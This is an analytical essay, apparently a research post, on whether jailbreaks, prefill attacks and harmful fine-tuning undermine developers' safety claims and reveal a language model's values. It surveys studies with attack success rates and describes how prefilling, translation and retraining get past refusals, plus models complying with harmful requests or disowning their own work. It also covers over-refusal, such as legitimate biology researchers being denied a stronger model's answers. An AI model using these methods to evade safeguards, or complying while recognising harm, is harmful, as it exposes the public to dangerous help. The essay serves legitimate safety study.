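By 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had become more pessimistic about refusals. *AI as Normal Technology* calls the brittleness of refusals inherent and unlikely to be fixable. It rejects the idea of giving the model more information about each user to help it judge their intentions, because the model would need extensive access to personal data. That would conflict with the security principle of giving each part of a system only the access it needs, and attackers might steal the data. The essay still credits alignment with reducing harmful output and with creating "friction against casual threat actors".

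Later tests support part of this. The UK's AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks, so developers seem unable to remove the weakness completely. But its experts needed hours to break the best-defended systems, and FAR.AI's fixed attacks failed on two of four models, so refusals and filters together can now delay serious attackers, not just casual ones.

The two researchers returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They would rather governments invest in resilience than restrict what AI companies can release. This could mean better screening of synthetic DNA orders, or helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their software. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help, but think open-weight models would catch up within a few months.

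Rescorla similarly thinks it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and recommends focusing on the effects of the misuse, though he considers safeguards on hosted models modestly effective. These are reasons for a government not to rely on refusals, but a developer who makes a specific claim about refusals still has to show that it is true.

### Safety without operating conditions

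Safety engineers are wary of claims about a model alone for a different reason, because they judge a system in the setting where people will use it. McDermid and colleagues imagine the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home, it has to limit its force when it touches frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. An engineer who examined only the robot couldn't tell which protections it needed.

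The car industry has a procedure for assessing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into, but McDermid and colleagues say this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that could drive a single wheel or a whole axle, and covering the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. Developers of general-purpose models face a much larger version of this problem, because people can use a language model for almost any task that involves text.

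The missing context also makes it hard to judge how bad a test result is. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, while success rates in some jailbreak tests are in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues write that such rates seem very far from acceptable, but that this depends on the context of use.

An attack success rate covers only attacks, while the engineers' target covers all operations. If *q* is the share of requests that are attacks and *r* is the share of attacks that succeed, successful attacks make up *qr* of all requests. For example, if one in every 200,000 requests is an attack and 20 percent of attacks succeed, one request in a million is a successful attack.

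An engineer might accept that rate for a minor fault, but it would be much too high if each success could lead to a mass-casualty weapon. The developer also can't hold *q* constant, because attackers decide how often to attack and can concentrate on whatever worked last time, whereas the thickness of fog doesn't depend on how well a car's sensors see through it.

David Manheim argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* that checking whether a model is safe is meaningless without a standard for safety. He also calls a model unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what people can safely use it for, which is hard to reconcile with his first point. One commenter replied that there is no explicit standard for grizzly bears either, yet people can sensibly discuss when a bear is safe. Manheim then suggested a narrower claim, that nobody can call a system safe in a particular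 way unless it could reasonably be called unsafe in that way.

The narrower version is more convincing, and it creates a problem for a developer who blames the user for every harmful output. If no output could count as a failure, the developer claims nothing by calling the model safe.

### Where refusals belong

Jeffrey Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system is safe because an engineer restricted its outputs, so nobody can get weapon instructions out of it, however capable the model inside is. A chatbot can send the user almost any text, so its developer has to rely on the model's refusals and on whatever filters surround it.

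This supports Cullen O'Keefe's point in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, from May 2024, that some safety measures belong in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they don't think alignment is useless. They and O'Keefe disagree less than their titles suggest, because he is mainly discussing where to put safeguards, while they are asking whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone. But once a developer has chosen to put a safeguard in the model, trying to force harmful output from the model is a fair test of that safeguard.

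McDermid and colleagues also allow for this. Their outline of a complete safety case includes a part about the general-purpose model, with claims about particular dangerous capabilities and the guardrails against them. Other parts cover the system around the model and the setting in which people use it.

Building refusals into a model makes the most sense when the developer can reject harmless requests along with harmful ones and still have a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person pictured consented. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes, and that this tradeoff is worthwhile. Refusing to write any emails would also prevent phishing, but few people would want a model with that restriction.

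Context seldom makes a detailed answer about weapons of mass destruction harmless. Few people have a legitimate need for instructions on spreading a pathogen, and a developer can make exceptions for vetted laboratories, as Anthropic does. General questions about biology are much harder to deal with. Anthropic had Fable 5 pass most of them to a weaker model. This was a large step towards the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor had described, and it denied legitimate researchers the stronger model's answers to those questions.

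*Position* (2026), which argues that controlling a model's capabilities should be a separate goal from aligning it, goes further than O'Keefe. It says alignment often depends on context and people's preferences, whereas capability control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone deliberately tries to break them. It recommends combining control of the training data, changes to the model's weights or internal workings, and filters on the finished product. A developer who claims to have set such a limit can't dismiss forced output, because the limit is meant to withstand force. The paper lists the dual-use nature of knowledge as an unsolved problem, so even its supporters can't assume that harmful knowledge will be easy to separate from the rest of a subject.

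### When a developer advertises refusals

A developer that advertises refusals has made them part of the product. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier described Fable 5 as the supposedly safe version of Mythos Preview, with guardrails to ensure that nobody could use it to create cyberattacks, and remarked that people got around the restriction within days. He was right to count the guardrails as part of what Anthropic offered, but "ensure" is stronger than the launch post supports, given Anthropic's admission there about universal jailbreaks.

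The argument from context gives Anthropic a partial defence. The company can't promise that nobody will misuse a model's code repairs, and such misuse doesn't show that a safeguard failed. Working exploit code is different, because Anthropic's classifiers are supposed to block it and a reader can recognise it without knowing who asked for it or why. If a user gets an exploit past the classifiers, that counts against the claim that they block exploits, even if the user had bad intentions.

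Tests of a model alone can support a claim that it refuses a named kind of request under a stated kind of attack, but not a claim that nobody will be able to misuse it. Forced output can refute the first claim. Whether the developer also has a legal duty to guard against foreseeable misuse is a separate question, as is what the output reveals about the model's values.

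## Does a jailbreak show that the model has not learned the right values?

How well a filter stops jailbreaks is poor evidence about the values of the model behind it. For example, FAR.AI's attacks on Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, but the filters may have blocked answers that the model would have given without them.

The model's own refusals are better evidence of whether it has learned the right values. Developers train a model on examples of requests to refuse, and hope that it learns a general rule against helping people cause harm. If a jailbreak gets past those refusals, the model may have learned some other rule.

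### A simple rule that fails under translation

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment, in which a model has learned an objective other than the one its training rewarded. Alignment by default is the optimistic view that capable models will pick up human values fairly easily because the text they learn from is full of them.

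If the optimists were right, "don't help people cause serious harm" should be one of the easiest rules to learn. It is simple and common in the training text, and developers have spent years reinforcing it. The post considers only blatant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. No human rater marked such a recipe as a good answer, so the feedback used in training was correct, and companies have strong commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks. Yet models that refuse a request stated plainly have answered it after someone translated it into another language or changed its format.

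The post concludes that these models learned a narrow stand-in for the rule, perhaps something like "refuse requests that resemble the ones in safety training". The stand-in and the real rule give the same answers during training and differ only on unfamiliar inputs, so training does not correct a model that has learned the stand-in.

This is a good argument against at least the more confident versions of alignment by default. It is less conclusive about values, because a model might answer a translated request only because it is worse at recognising harm in that language. According to the post, this explanation doesn't fit models that "seem to know the rule and break it anyway". Whether a jailbreak is evidence about a model's values therefore depends largely on whether the model recognises the harm while it is complying.

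One commenter thought the evidence showed only that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how perfect it needs to be. The post also acknowledges that eventually fixing jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, since developers would have needed years of trial and error to do it.

### Control by the developer and control by the user

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this kind of reasoning in *AI is easy to control*, writing that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method" (quoted by the researcher Sam Marks in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, 2023). In their view, a person who jailbreaks a model gets what he wants from it, so a human is still in control.

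Marks replied that the developer had "failed at alignment", even though the attacker succeeded. The developer wanted a model that would never say anything racist, whatever anyone typed, but a little adversarial pressure is enough to make it say something racist. He thought the cause was partly a tendency left over from the model's first round of training, which teaches it to continue a text the way a web page plausibly would. Removing such tendencies is part of aligning a model.

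Belrose and Pope have a point if the worry is that an AI will pursue plans of its own. A model that does whatever the latest user talks it into shows no sign of a hidden goal. But it also hasn't reliably learned to avoid harm, which is what the developer was trying to teach it. A jailbreak is therefore decent evidence that a good value is missing or weak, but hardly any evidence that the model has a bad one.

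Someone can accept Marks's reply without expecting a catastrophe. Marks was very optimistic about staying safe with language models not much smarter than people. He worried mainly that far more intelligent systems might learn to produce work that looks good to human evaluators instead of work that is good. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another critique of the essay, denied that people concerned about existential risk use jailbreaks as an argument, though the 2026 post does use them that way.

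Another commenter defended Belrose and Pope by arguing that a human, not the AI, has to carry out the jailbreak. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes something close to an exception in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. After further training on harmless maths or code problems, these models sometimes complied when a user made a harmful request without a cover story, because they supplied their own innocent assumptions about the user.

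### Good values and false beliefs

A person with good values can do something terrible after being lied to. A commenter on the LessWrong post gave the example of *Ender's Game*, a novel in which a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him it is a simulation. Another commenter replied that the boy didn't know he was doing harm. We would call a person unethical if someone talked him into a murder he knew was very wrong, and this commenter thought most jailbreaks are more like that case.

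A third commenter disagreed about how jailbreaks work, arguing that many describe unusual circumstances in which helping would be the right thing to do. A model that believes such a story is gullible, but its moral reasoning may be sound. The commenter took these jailbreaks as evidence of good values, since an attacker wouldn't need a moral pretext if the model had no morals.

That is a reasonable account of jailbreaks that tell a story, but it doesn't explain the apparently meaningless strings of text that automated searches find, or the translated and reformatted requests, which contain no lie. The commenter also noted that a carefully tuned jailbreak usually works less well after someone paraphrases it. A convincing lie should still work when paraphrased, so the exact wording probably has some effect unrelated to deception. The commenter suggested that datasets of real jailbreaks could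 show how common each type is, but nobody in the discussion had checked.

### Does a jailbroken model still register the harm?

Researchers can compare the numbers a model computes when it processes harmful requests with those it computes for harmless ones. They call a consistent difference between the two a direction. *HARC* (2026) reports separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The two directions diverge in some layers, or stages of the computation. *HARC* hypothesises that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present.

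If they are right, a model can comply with a request that it still represents as harmful. Work on other attacks is consistent with this. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that requests a model answered after prefilling scored just as harmful as those it refused. However, the researchers measured this signal at a point before the attacker's words, so those words couldn't have affected it. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) altered the weights of two small models by several methods. Some of the altered models complied with harmful requests while still judging them to be policy violations, but others largely lost that judgement.

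These findings give some support to the premise that jailbroken models recognise harm, but they don't show what role that recognition plays. A signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones shows that the model has this information, but not that the model uses it in deciding how to respond.

A jailbreak could have deceived the model even if the harm signal persists. A surgeon knows that cutting a patient causes an injury but believes that the operation justifies it. Similarly, a model could represent a request as harmful while a false story makes an exception seem justified. To test whether a model was fooled or is indifferent to the harm, researchers could keep the jailbreak's story and add clear evidence that it is false. If the model still complied, deception would be a very unlikely explanation. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the added text might have broken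 the jailbreak for an unrelated reason.

### Conflicting norms

The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025) gives a different explanation in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Many of the most effective jailbreaks create such a conflict and emphasise the bad consequences of refusing. Millière defines alignment purely by behaviour, because having moral values might require beliefs or desires that language models lack.

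Millière draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that carries some weight and what a person ought to do all things considered. A promise creates a duty, for example, but preventing a serious accident can override it. People can stop and weigh conflicting duties. Millière argues that standard training gives a model dispositions to help and to refuse but no reliable way to decide between them, so the model follows whichever one the wording of the prompt activates more strongly.

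A conflict between helping and avoiding harm is different from gullibility. If a student asks for help rehearsing the case for a repugnant position before a debate, the model faces that conflict even if the student is telling the truth. Models can also readily identify far-fetched cover stories when asked directly whether they are plausible, so ignorance of the world can't be the whole problem.

People fall for similar tricks. A caller who poses as a colleague with an urgent deadline may persuade an employee to break a security rule. Such tricks work best on people who are rushed, stressed or overloaded. Millière thinks that humans are much harder to fool overall than models because they can deliberate, and that training makes them even harder to fool.

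For Millière, a model that genuinely deliberates must detect a conflict between norms, weigh the norms, resolve the conflict on principle, and then act on that resolution. He found that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, often failed at the last step even when it had detected the conflict. It could mention a safety concern in its written reasoning and then give the harmful answer anyway. In another case, it refused in its final answer after writing out the dangerous information in its reasoning.

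OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Millière considers this promising, though 28 percent of attacks on OpenAI's o1 still succeeded in a benchmark test of the most effective jailbreaks. Both o1 and R1 are now old, and newer products are much harder to jailbreak. But some of the improvement comes from filters, so it isn't clear how much better the models themselves have become at handling conflicting norms.

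Millière largely agrees with the LessWrong post that training has produced something narrower than the intended rule. But his diagnosis is milder, because a model could have roughly the right norms and still rank them badly. His diagnosis also fits some jailbreaks better than others. For example, merely translating a request gives the model no new reason to help, and Millière classes this separately as obfuscation. He accepts that deliberation wouldn't stop every attack, but thinks that attacks that don't create a conflict between norms are generally easier to block by other means.

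### A different character

A language model can write in the voice of many characters because it has learned from text by and about all sorts of people. Later training makes one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant, the default. The commenter who called jailbroken models gullible also argued that many jailbreaks work by replacing this assistant with another character, so the assistant's own values may still be fine. On this view, a language model as a whole is neither aligned nor misaligned, because some of its characters are aligned and others aren't.

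Andreoletti, apparently the post's author, agreed that it makes more sense to talk about the alignment of characters, but replied that the safety of the model as a whole is what matters. Alignment by default would have to make it easy both to train a character with good values and to keep that character dominant even when people attack the model. Andreoletti considered jailbreaks strong evidence that the character is not dominant enough, but only weak evidence against the assistant's values, since some jailbreaks succeed without changing the character. The commenter agreed about dominance and pointed to research on keeping the default character in place.

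The character explanation can defend a claim about the assistant, but not a claim about everything the released weights will produce. Someone harmed by a weapon is harmed just as much if a different character wrote the instructions. The ability to write other characters isn't a defect in itself, because novelists want models that can write convincing villains, but the model fails when the villain gives the reader real instructions for causing harm.

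### A theorem about harmful components

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave a similar idea a mathematical form. They score each sentence for some behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then describe the text that a model would produce without any prompt as a mixture:

**P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊**

P₋ is a badly behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The theorem assumes that:

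- the weight α of the bad component is greater than zero;
- the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt;
- text from the bad component remains distinguishable from text by the good one, so that each further sentence is more probable under P₋ by an average log-ratio greater than β, where β is positive.

The model's weights also stay fixed. Under these assumptions, for any margin ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The length that guarantees this, in sentences, is:

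**(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β**

The prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad component. Each one makes it more likely that the text belongs to that component, much as each new clue changes the odds between two suspects. If every sentence raises the log-odds by exactly β, the odds of the bad component after n sentences are:

**α/(1 − α) × e^(βn)**

Suppose a harmful component has a weight of 0.001 and each added sentence multiplies its odds by e (about 2.72). Suppose also that it produces a harmful sentence 60 percent of the time and the other component never does.

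| Sentences added | Share of the harmful component | Chance that the next sentence is harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 13% | 8% |
| 7 | 52% | 31% |
| 10 | 96% | 57% |
| 14 | 99.9% | 60% |

Making the harmful component rarer helps only a little. If its weight were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, an attacker would need only about seven more sentences to raise it to the same share. In a conversation, however, the model's own refusals count as text from the good component and lower the harmful component's share, so the attacker has to write more.

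Under the theorem, a prompt can only make a model behave like its harmful component. In the example, the chance of a harmful sentence therefore never exceeds 60 percent, however long the prompt. The theorem also applies only to models that meet its assumptions. People often take it to mean that the right prompt can drive every model to any bad behaviour with near certainty. A commenter on the LessWrong post made that claim, then retracted it after rereading the paper.

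Splitting the model into two components assumes little, because any probability distribution can be written as a mixture. The important assumption is that one component stays both harmful and distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. Suppose the first sentence of the prompt multiplied the odds of the harmful component by e, and each later sentence had half the effect on the log-odds of the one before. The odds could then never rise by more than a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a harmful component that started with a 0.1 percent share would stay below 0.74 percent. Wolf and colleagues show that misalignment is still possible if the distinction between the components fades slowly, but the fading has to be slower than in this example.

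"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" used Llama 2 13B chat to test the idea that a prompt can bring out a badly behaved component of a model. The paper had no way to extract a real component, so it used a second copy of the model, trained to behave badly, as a substitute. Prompting the original model with a few sentences from this copy made its average behaviour score negative. This is some evidence that the mechanism is realistic, but the tests were about agreeableness and attitudes to immigration, and requests for help with weapons might work differently.

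Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish. Their experiments gave some tentative support for this, as their estimate of β was about five times higher for the model with this training than for the one without it. If training reduced α from one in a thousand to one in a million but raised β from 1 to 5, the harmful component would reach half the total in three sentences instead of seven.

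The theorem doesn't cover an outside filter, because the proof concerns only the text that the model generates. Suppose a separate classifier blocks 99 percent of harmful sentences. After ten added sentences, the model in the example would still write a harmful sentence 57 percent of the time, but one would reach the user only about 0.6 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't prove that an attacker could fool the classifier too, although one might be able to. A strict enough limit on prompt length could also help.

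The filter does not remove the component that writes harmful text. But having that component doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant has bad values, since the model could use the same component to write villains for novelists.

### Inputs that nobody would normally write

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used the term "adversarial alignment" for the question of whether a model stays aligned when a user constructs the worst possible input for it. They took the approach from research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can cause absurd mistakes.

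Automated attacks on text were still weak. The better of the two that the researchers tried got the open-weight chat model Vicuna to produce toxic text at most 8 percent of the time, even when it could choose up to 30 tokens. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attack was poor, the researchers ran the attack on GPT-2, an older model, using test cases they had already solved by brute force. The attack failed on nearly nine in ten of these cases, and on about seven in ten when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failures against Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was aligned.

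Images were much easier to exploit. By adjusting the pixels, Carlini and colleagues got every image-reading model they tested to produce toxic text in every trial. They conjectured that better attacks would do the same with text alone. Later automated jailbreaks, including the technique that the UK's AI Security Institute announced in 2026, have largely confirmed this.

It is hard to draw conclusions about a model's values from such attacks. The altered pixels act more like a drug than like a reason to be rude or a false story, and we don't usually judge people's characters by what they say when drugged. The test for toxicity was also crude, since it only searched for particular words. In one case Vicuna swore at the user and immediately added that it was joking, but the attack still counted as a success.

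An input found by a long search may also never turn up in ordinary use. If it occurs in one conversation in a trillion, the model's response to it is a negligible part of how the model usually behaves. In the LessWrong discussion, a critic of the theorem made a related point about cryptography. Every password system has an input that defeats it, the right password, and the system is secure because that input is too hard to find.

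This objection is strong for jailbreaks that use meaningless strings or altered pixels, but much weaker for those that use translation. Millions of people write to language models in languages other than English. If a model refuses to explain in English how to make a nerve agent but explains it in another language, people can discover the gap without a long search. Such a failure is much better evidence that the model learned a narrow rule than is a failure on a string that a computer took days to find.

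Rarity is also less reassuring when a model works alone for long periods, because it will encounter many situations unlike its training even if nobody searches for them. Standard jailbreak tests reveal little about such cases. They measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, as yongzx notes in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*. Research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, uses broader tests. To learn about a model's values, researchers also need to see what it does when nobody asks for anything harmful.

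## Is it still the same model if the attacker writes its answer or retrains it?

People use "the same model" in a narrow sense, to mean the same weights, and in a wider sense, to mean whatever a company sells under one name. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share weights but have different names, so they are the same model only in the narrow sense. Anthropic (2026) tested Mythos 5 to measure the underlying abilities and Fable 5 to find out what the public would get.

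Prefilling leaves the released weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them, even if the developer hosts the fine-tuned model under the old name.

### How much depends on the opening words

After a harmful request, a safety-trained model is likely to start refusing, and once it has started, it will most likely continue. If the answer begins as though the model had agreed, a refusal becomes much less likely.

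Suppose that a model starts to comply with a certain request 0.1 percent of the time, and that after starting it goes on to write something harmful 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that no other opening leads to harm. If *s* is the chance of a compliant opening and *c* is the chance of a harmful continuation, the probability of harm is:

**P(harm) = s × c = 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009**

The model therefore gives a harmful answer to 0.09 percent of plain requests. Prefilling sets *s* to 1, which raises the figure to 90 percent without changing the weights. The table compares this model with two invented alternatives.

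| Model | Starts to comply | Continues after starting | Harm on plain requests | Harm after prefilling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety training | 50% | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Safety training that changes only the opening | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 90% |
| Safety training that also teaches the model to stop partway | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | 1% |

Training only the opening of a model's answers makes it 500 times safer on plain requests but no safer when an attacker prefills the start of an answer. A developer who tested only plain requests would see an excellent result without learning whether the model could recover from a bad start.

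A model can also start an answer badly without prefilling, for example if someone keeps repeating a plain request. Some jailbreaks may work by getting the model to write a compliant opening itself.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues showed that the safety training of that period changed a model's probabilities most for the first few tokens of an answer. They also wrote the first few words of a refusal for models with no safety training, and the models usually went on refusing. A prefilled refusal could make a model without safety training look fairly safe, just as a prefilled agreement could make a safety-trained model look unsafe.

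The same researchers trained a Llama 2 model to go back to refusing after starting a harmful answer. When they prefilled the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate fell from about 42 percent to about 3 percent with this training. Developers can therefore reduce the weakness, at least in a small model and against simple attacks, which makes it harder to dismiss prefilling as a trick that no model could be expected to withstand.

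### Tests of prefilling

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefilling and covers 50 open-weight models from six providers. The researchers tried 23 kinds of opening on 179 plainly harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote five versions of each kind of opening for every request and counted the attack as successful if two automated judges both found that the answer to any one version gave strong, usable help.

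On most of the large recent models, the best single kind of opening worked on at least 74 percent of requests. The rate was 74 percent for GLM-4.7 and more than 90 percent for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS. When attackers could use all 23 kinds, they succeeded on close to 100 percent of requests for nearly every model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, but the combined attacks still worked on 75 percent of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

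The judges scored only what the model added after the prefilled words, which they never saw, so the attackers' own text could not count as a harmful answer. Struppek and colleagues also made the comparison without prefilling fair by sending each request 115 times, as often as in the attacks. With repetition alone, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests, so prefilling mostly saved the attacker time. Prefilling made a much larger difference for Kimi-K2-Thinking, which refused far more reliably without it.

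These models date from 2025 or earlier, but FAR.AI's later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that at least some newer models have the same weakness.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* investigates what happens inside a model when an attacker writes the start of its answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, a short affirmative opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 percent to 3 percent. In Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion weights and had much heavier safety training, refusals fell from 100 percent to 15 percent. Six different openings all reduced refusals to between 0 and 37 percent, so the effect didn't depend on one particular phrase.

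The study then tried to bring the refusals back. Adding the small Qwen model's internal signal for harmfulness to the first half of the response restored refusal in 42 percent of cases, about as often as adding it to the whole response. Adding it to the second half, at double strength, restored only 6 percent, and adding it at the very first position restored 9 percent. The decision to refuse therefore seems to depend on a stretch of several early tokens. ("Half" refers to a short passage here, consisting of the prefilled words and the next 18 tokens.)

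In another of the study's tests, refusals rose by 21 percentage points when the model could not draw on the prefilled words as it wrote the next ones. Blocking those words in a model without safety training reduced harmful content from 64 percent to 25 percent, while an equally large block elsewhere left it at 64 percent. That model has no refusal mechanism for the attack to switch off, so most of the opening's effect must come from the ordinary tendency of language models to continue a text the way it began.

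This is good evidence that a prefilled model is working as it always does, on an input that its safety training barely covered, and has not been damaged. But the study examined only a few small models and detected refusals by searching for set phrases. Newer models that reason at length before answering may work differently.

### Does the model treat the words as its own?

Some models can notice and reject text that someone else has inserted into their answers. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model preferred independent or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite answer and checked whether the model returned to its usual preference. Afterwards, they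 asked the model whether any of the earlier text had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9 and 35 percent of the insertions that went against its preferences, depending on where the researchers put them, and never misidentified its own text as inserted. When the researchers tampered with its reasoning, it returned to its usual preference in nearly half the trials. But when they wrote the start of its answer, in 28 percent of trials it followed the inserted preference and still identified the text as foreign afterwards.

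The questions were deliberately trivial, because a model that breaks off from a prefilled plan to take over the world may have noticed the tampering or may just be refusing to continue something harmful. Harmless questions avoid this ambiguity, but we can't infer much from them about how often a model would resist a prefilled weapons recipe.

Wang and colleagues also tested conversations that began with seriously misaligned actions attributed to the model. When asked, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier messages in 88 percent of these cases. The researchers had no comparable conversations that the model wrote itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly disown its own bad behaviour. In a coding test, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

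A model that detects that someone else wrote the start of its answer may behave better than it would if it had written the same start itself, which could lead testers to overestimate its alignment. Good behaviour after prefilling is therefore weaker evidence of alignment than it seems. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss when the model could tell that someone else began the harmful answer, because it continued despite having a reason to stop.

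### Who still offers prefilling

An older Anthropic guide for developers, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommends prefilling as a powerful way to skip introductions, get output in a fixed format and keep Claude in character during role-play. The company has since withdrawn the feature from its new models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, does not support prefilling, and requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error if they include it.

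Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 distinguishes two forms of prefilling. In partial-turn prefilling, the attacker leaves an unfinished answer for the model to complete. Anthropic calls this the more powerful form and says it is not generally available to outside users for Opus 4.6 or any newer model. In full-turn prefilling, the attacker inserts complete harmful messages in the model's name earlier in the conversation, and the model then writes a new message.

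Several other companies still sell the stronger form. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documentation describes a test feature that forces an answer to begin with the customer's text. Huawei Cloud supports it for tasks such as completing code and drafting email replies. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefilling through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* lists resistance to jailbreaks among the benefits, alongside role-play and keeping the model to one language. Prefilling can help resist jailbreaks because a business that builds a chatbot can use the opening words to steer the model towards a refusal, as easily as an attacker can use them to steer it away from one.

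Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling for Opus 4.6 changes the product but not the model. It supports a claim that customers can't get harmful help this way, but it provides no evidence that the model has become better at recovering from a harmful opening. That ability still matters if the weights are stolen, because the thief could prefill anything.

Anthropic treats a model's behaviour after prefilling as evidence about the model. Its alignment assessment of Sonnet 5 includes results from about 2,900 simulated investigations in which another AI system could insert messages in Sonnet 5's name. Sonnet 5 was somewhat more susceptible to full-turn prefilling than Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic counts as a regression, though it says the rate remained low.

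### When the developer sells the retraining

Fine-tuning a closed model differs from most attacks because the developer does the training, then stores and runs the new version for the customer.

In February 2025, FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also tested an open-weight model that DeepSeek had derived from R1, which the researchers could retrain without going through a company. They trained each model to respond to a jailbreak, so the attack changed both the weights and the input.

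Before training, the four models refused almost every harmful request. The researchers scored answers by how specific and convincing the harmful help was, and Gemini had the highest average, 6 percent. After training, every model scored above 80 percent and rarely refused. The researchers tried more than 30 versions of the attack on the DeepSeek model, and it gave seven answers even to the request it refused most often.

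A high score didn't always mean a useful model. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93 percent, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and the answers were much worse. They chose a different version for their main result after checking that it usually gave detailed answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic screened training data at the time, but the researchers got past the screening. Google did not block harmful data before training. Murphy and colleagues wrote that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to protect these services, since a simple filter on the finished models' answers would have stopped their attack. They didn't think such a filter would stop more sophisticated attacks.

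Customers can also weaken a model's refusals without intending to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained models on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests answered rose from about 5 percent to more than 30 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from less than 1 percent to more than 15 percent for a small Llama 2 chat model. These models are very old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they showed that retraining could undo safety training with no attacker involved.

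Providers have since made fine-tuning less widely available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service, and in April 2026 Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku, the Claude model FAR.AI tested, from its own platform. As with prefilling, closing a service protects future customers and the public, but it doesn't show that the weights resist retraining.

A developer that sells fine-tuning can exclude retrained copies from a safety claim about the original weights. If OpenAI had said only that GPT-4o as released refuses requests for weapons, a retrained copy that complies would not have contradicted it. But a claim about the company's service has to include retrained copies, because the company still runs them. Similarly, a car rental firm whose mechanics remove the speed limiter on request could truthfully say that its standard cars can't exceed the limit, but not that none of its cars can.

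Excluding retrained models from a safety claim is even harder to justify when retraining weakens the safeguards by accident. A business that trains a model on its own customer service records is doing what the developer invited it to do. If the model then starts to answer dangerous questions, the developer can't blame an attacker, and the business may have had no reason to expect it. A developer that sells this service should at least test retrained models before customers use them, or state that its safety results no longer apply.

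A developer in this position can still use safeguards that don't depend on the weights. It can filter the retrained model's answers, monitor the account and withdraw the copy.

### Attacks that need a privilege the attacker already has

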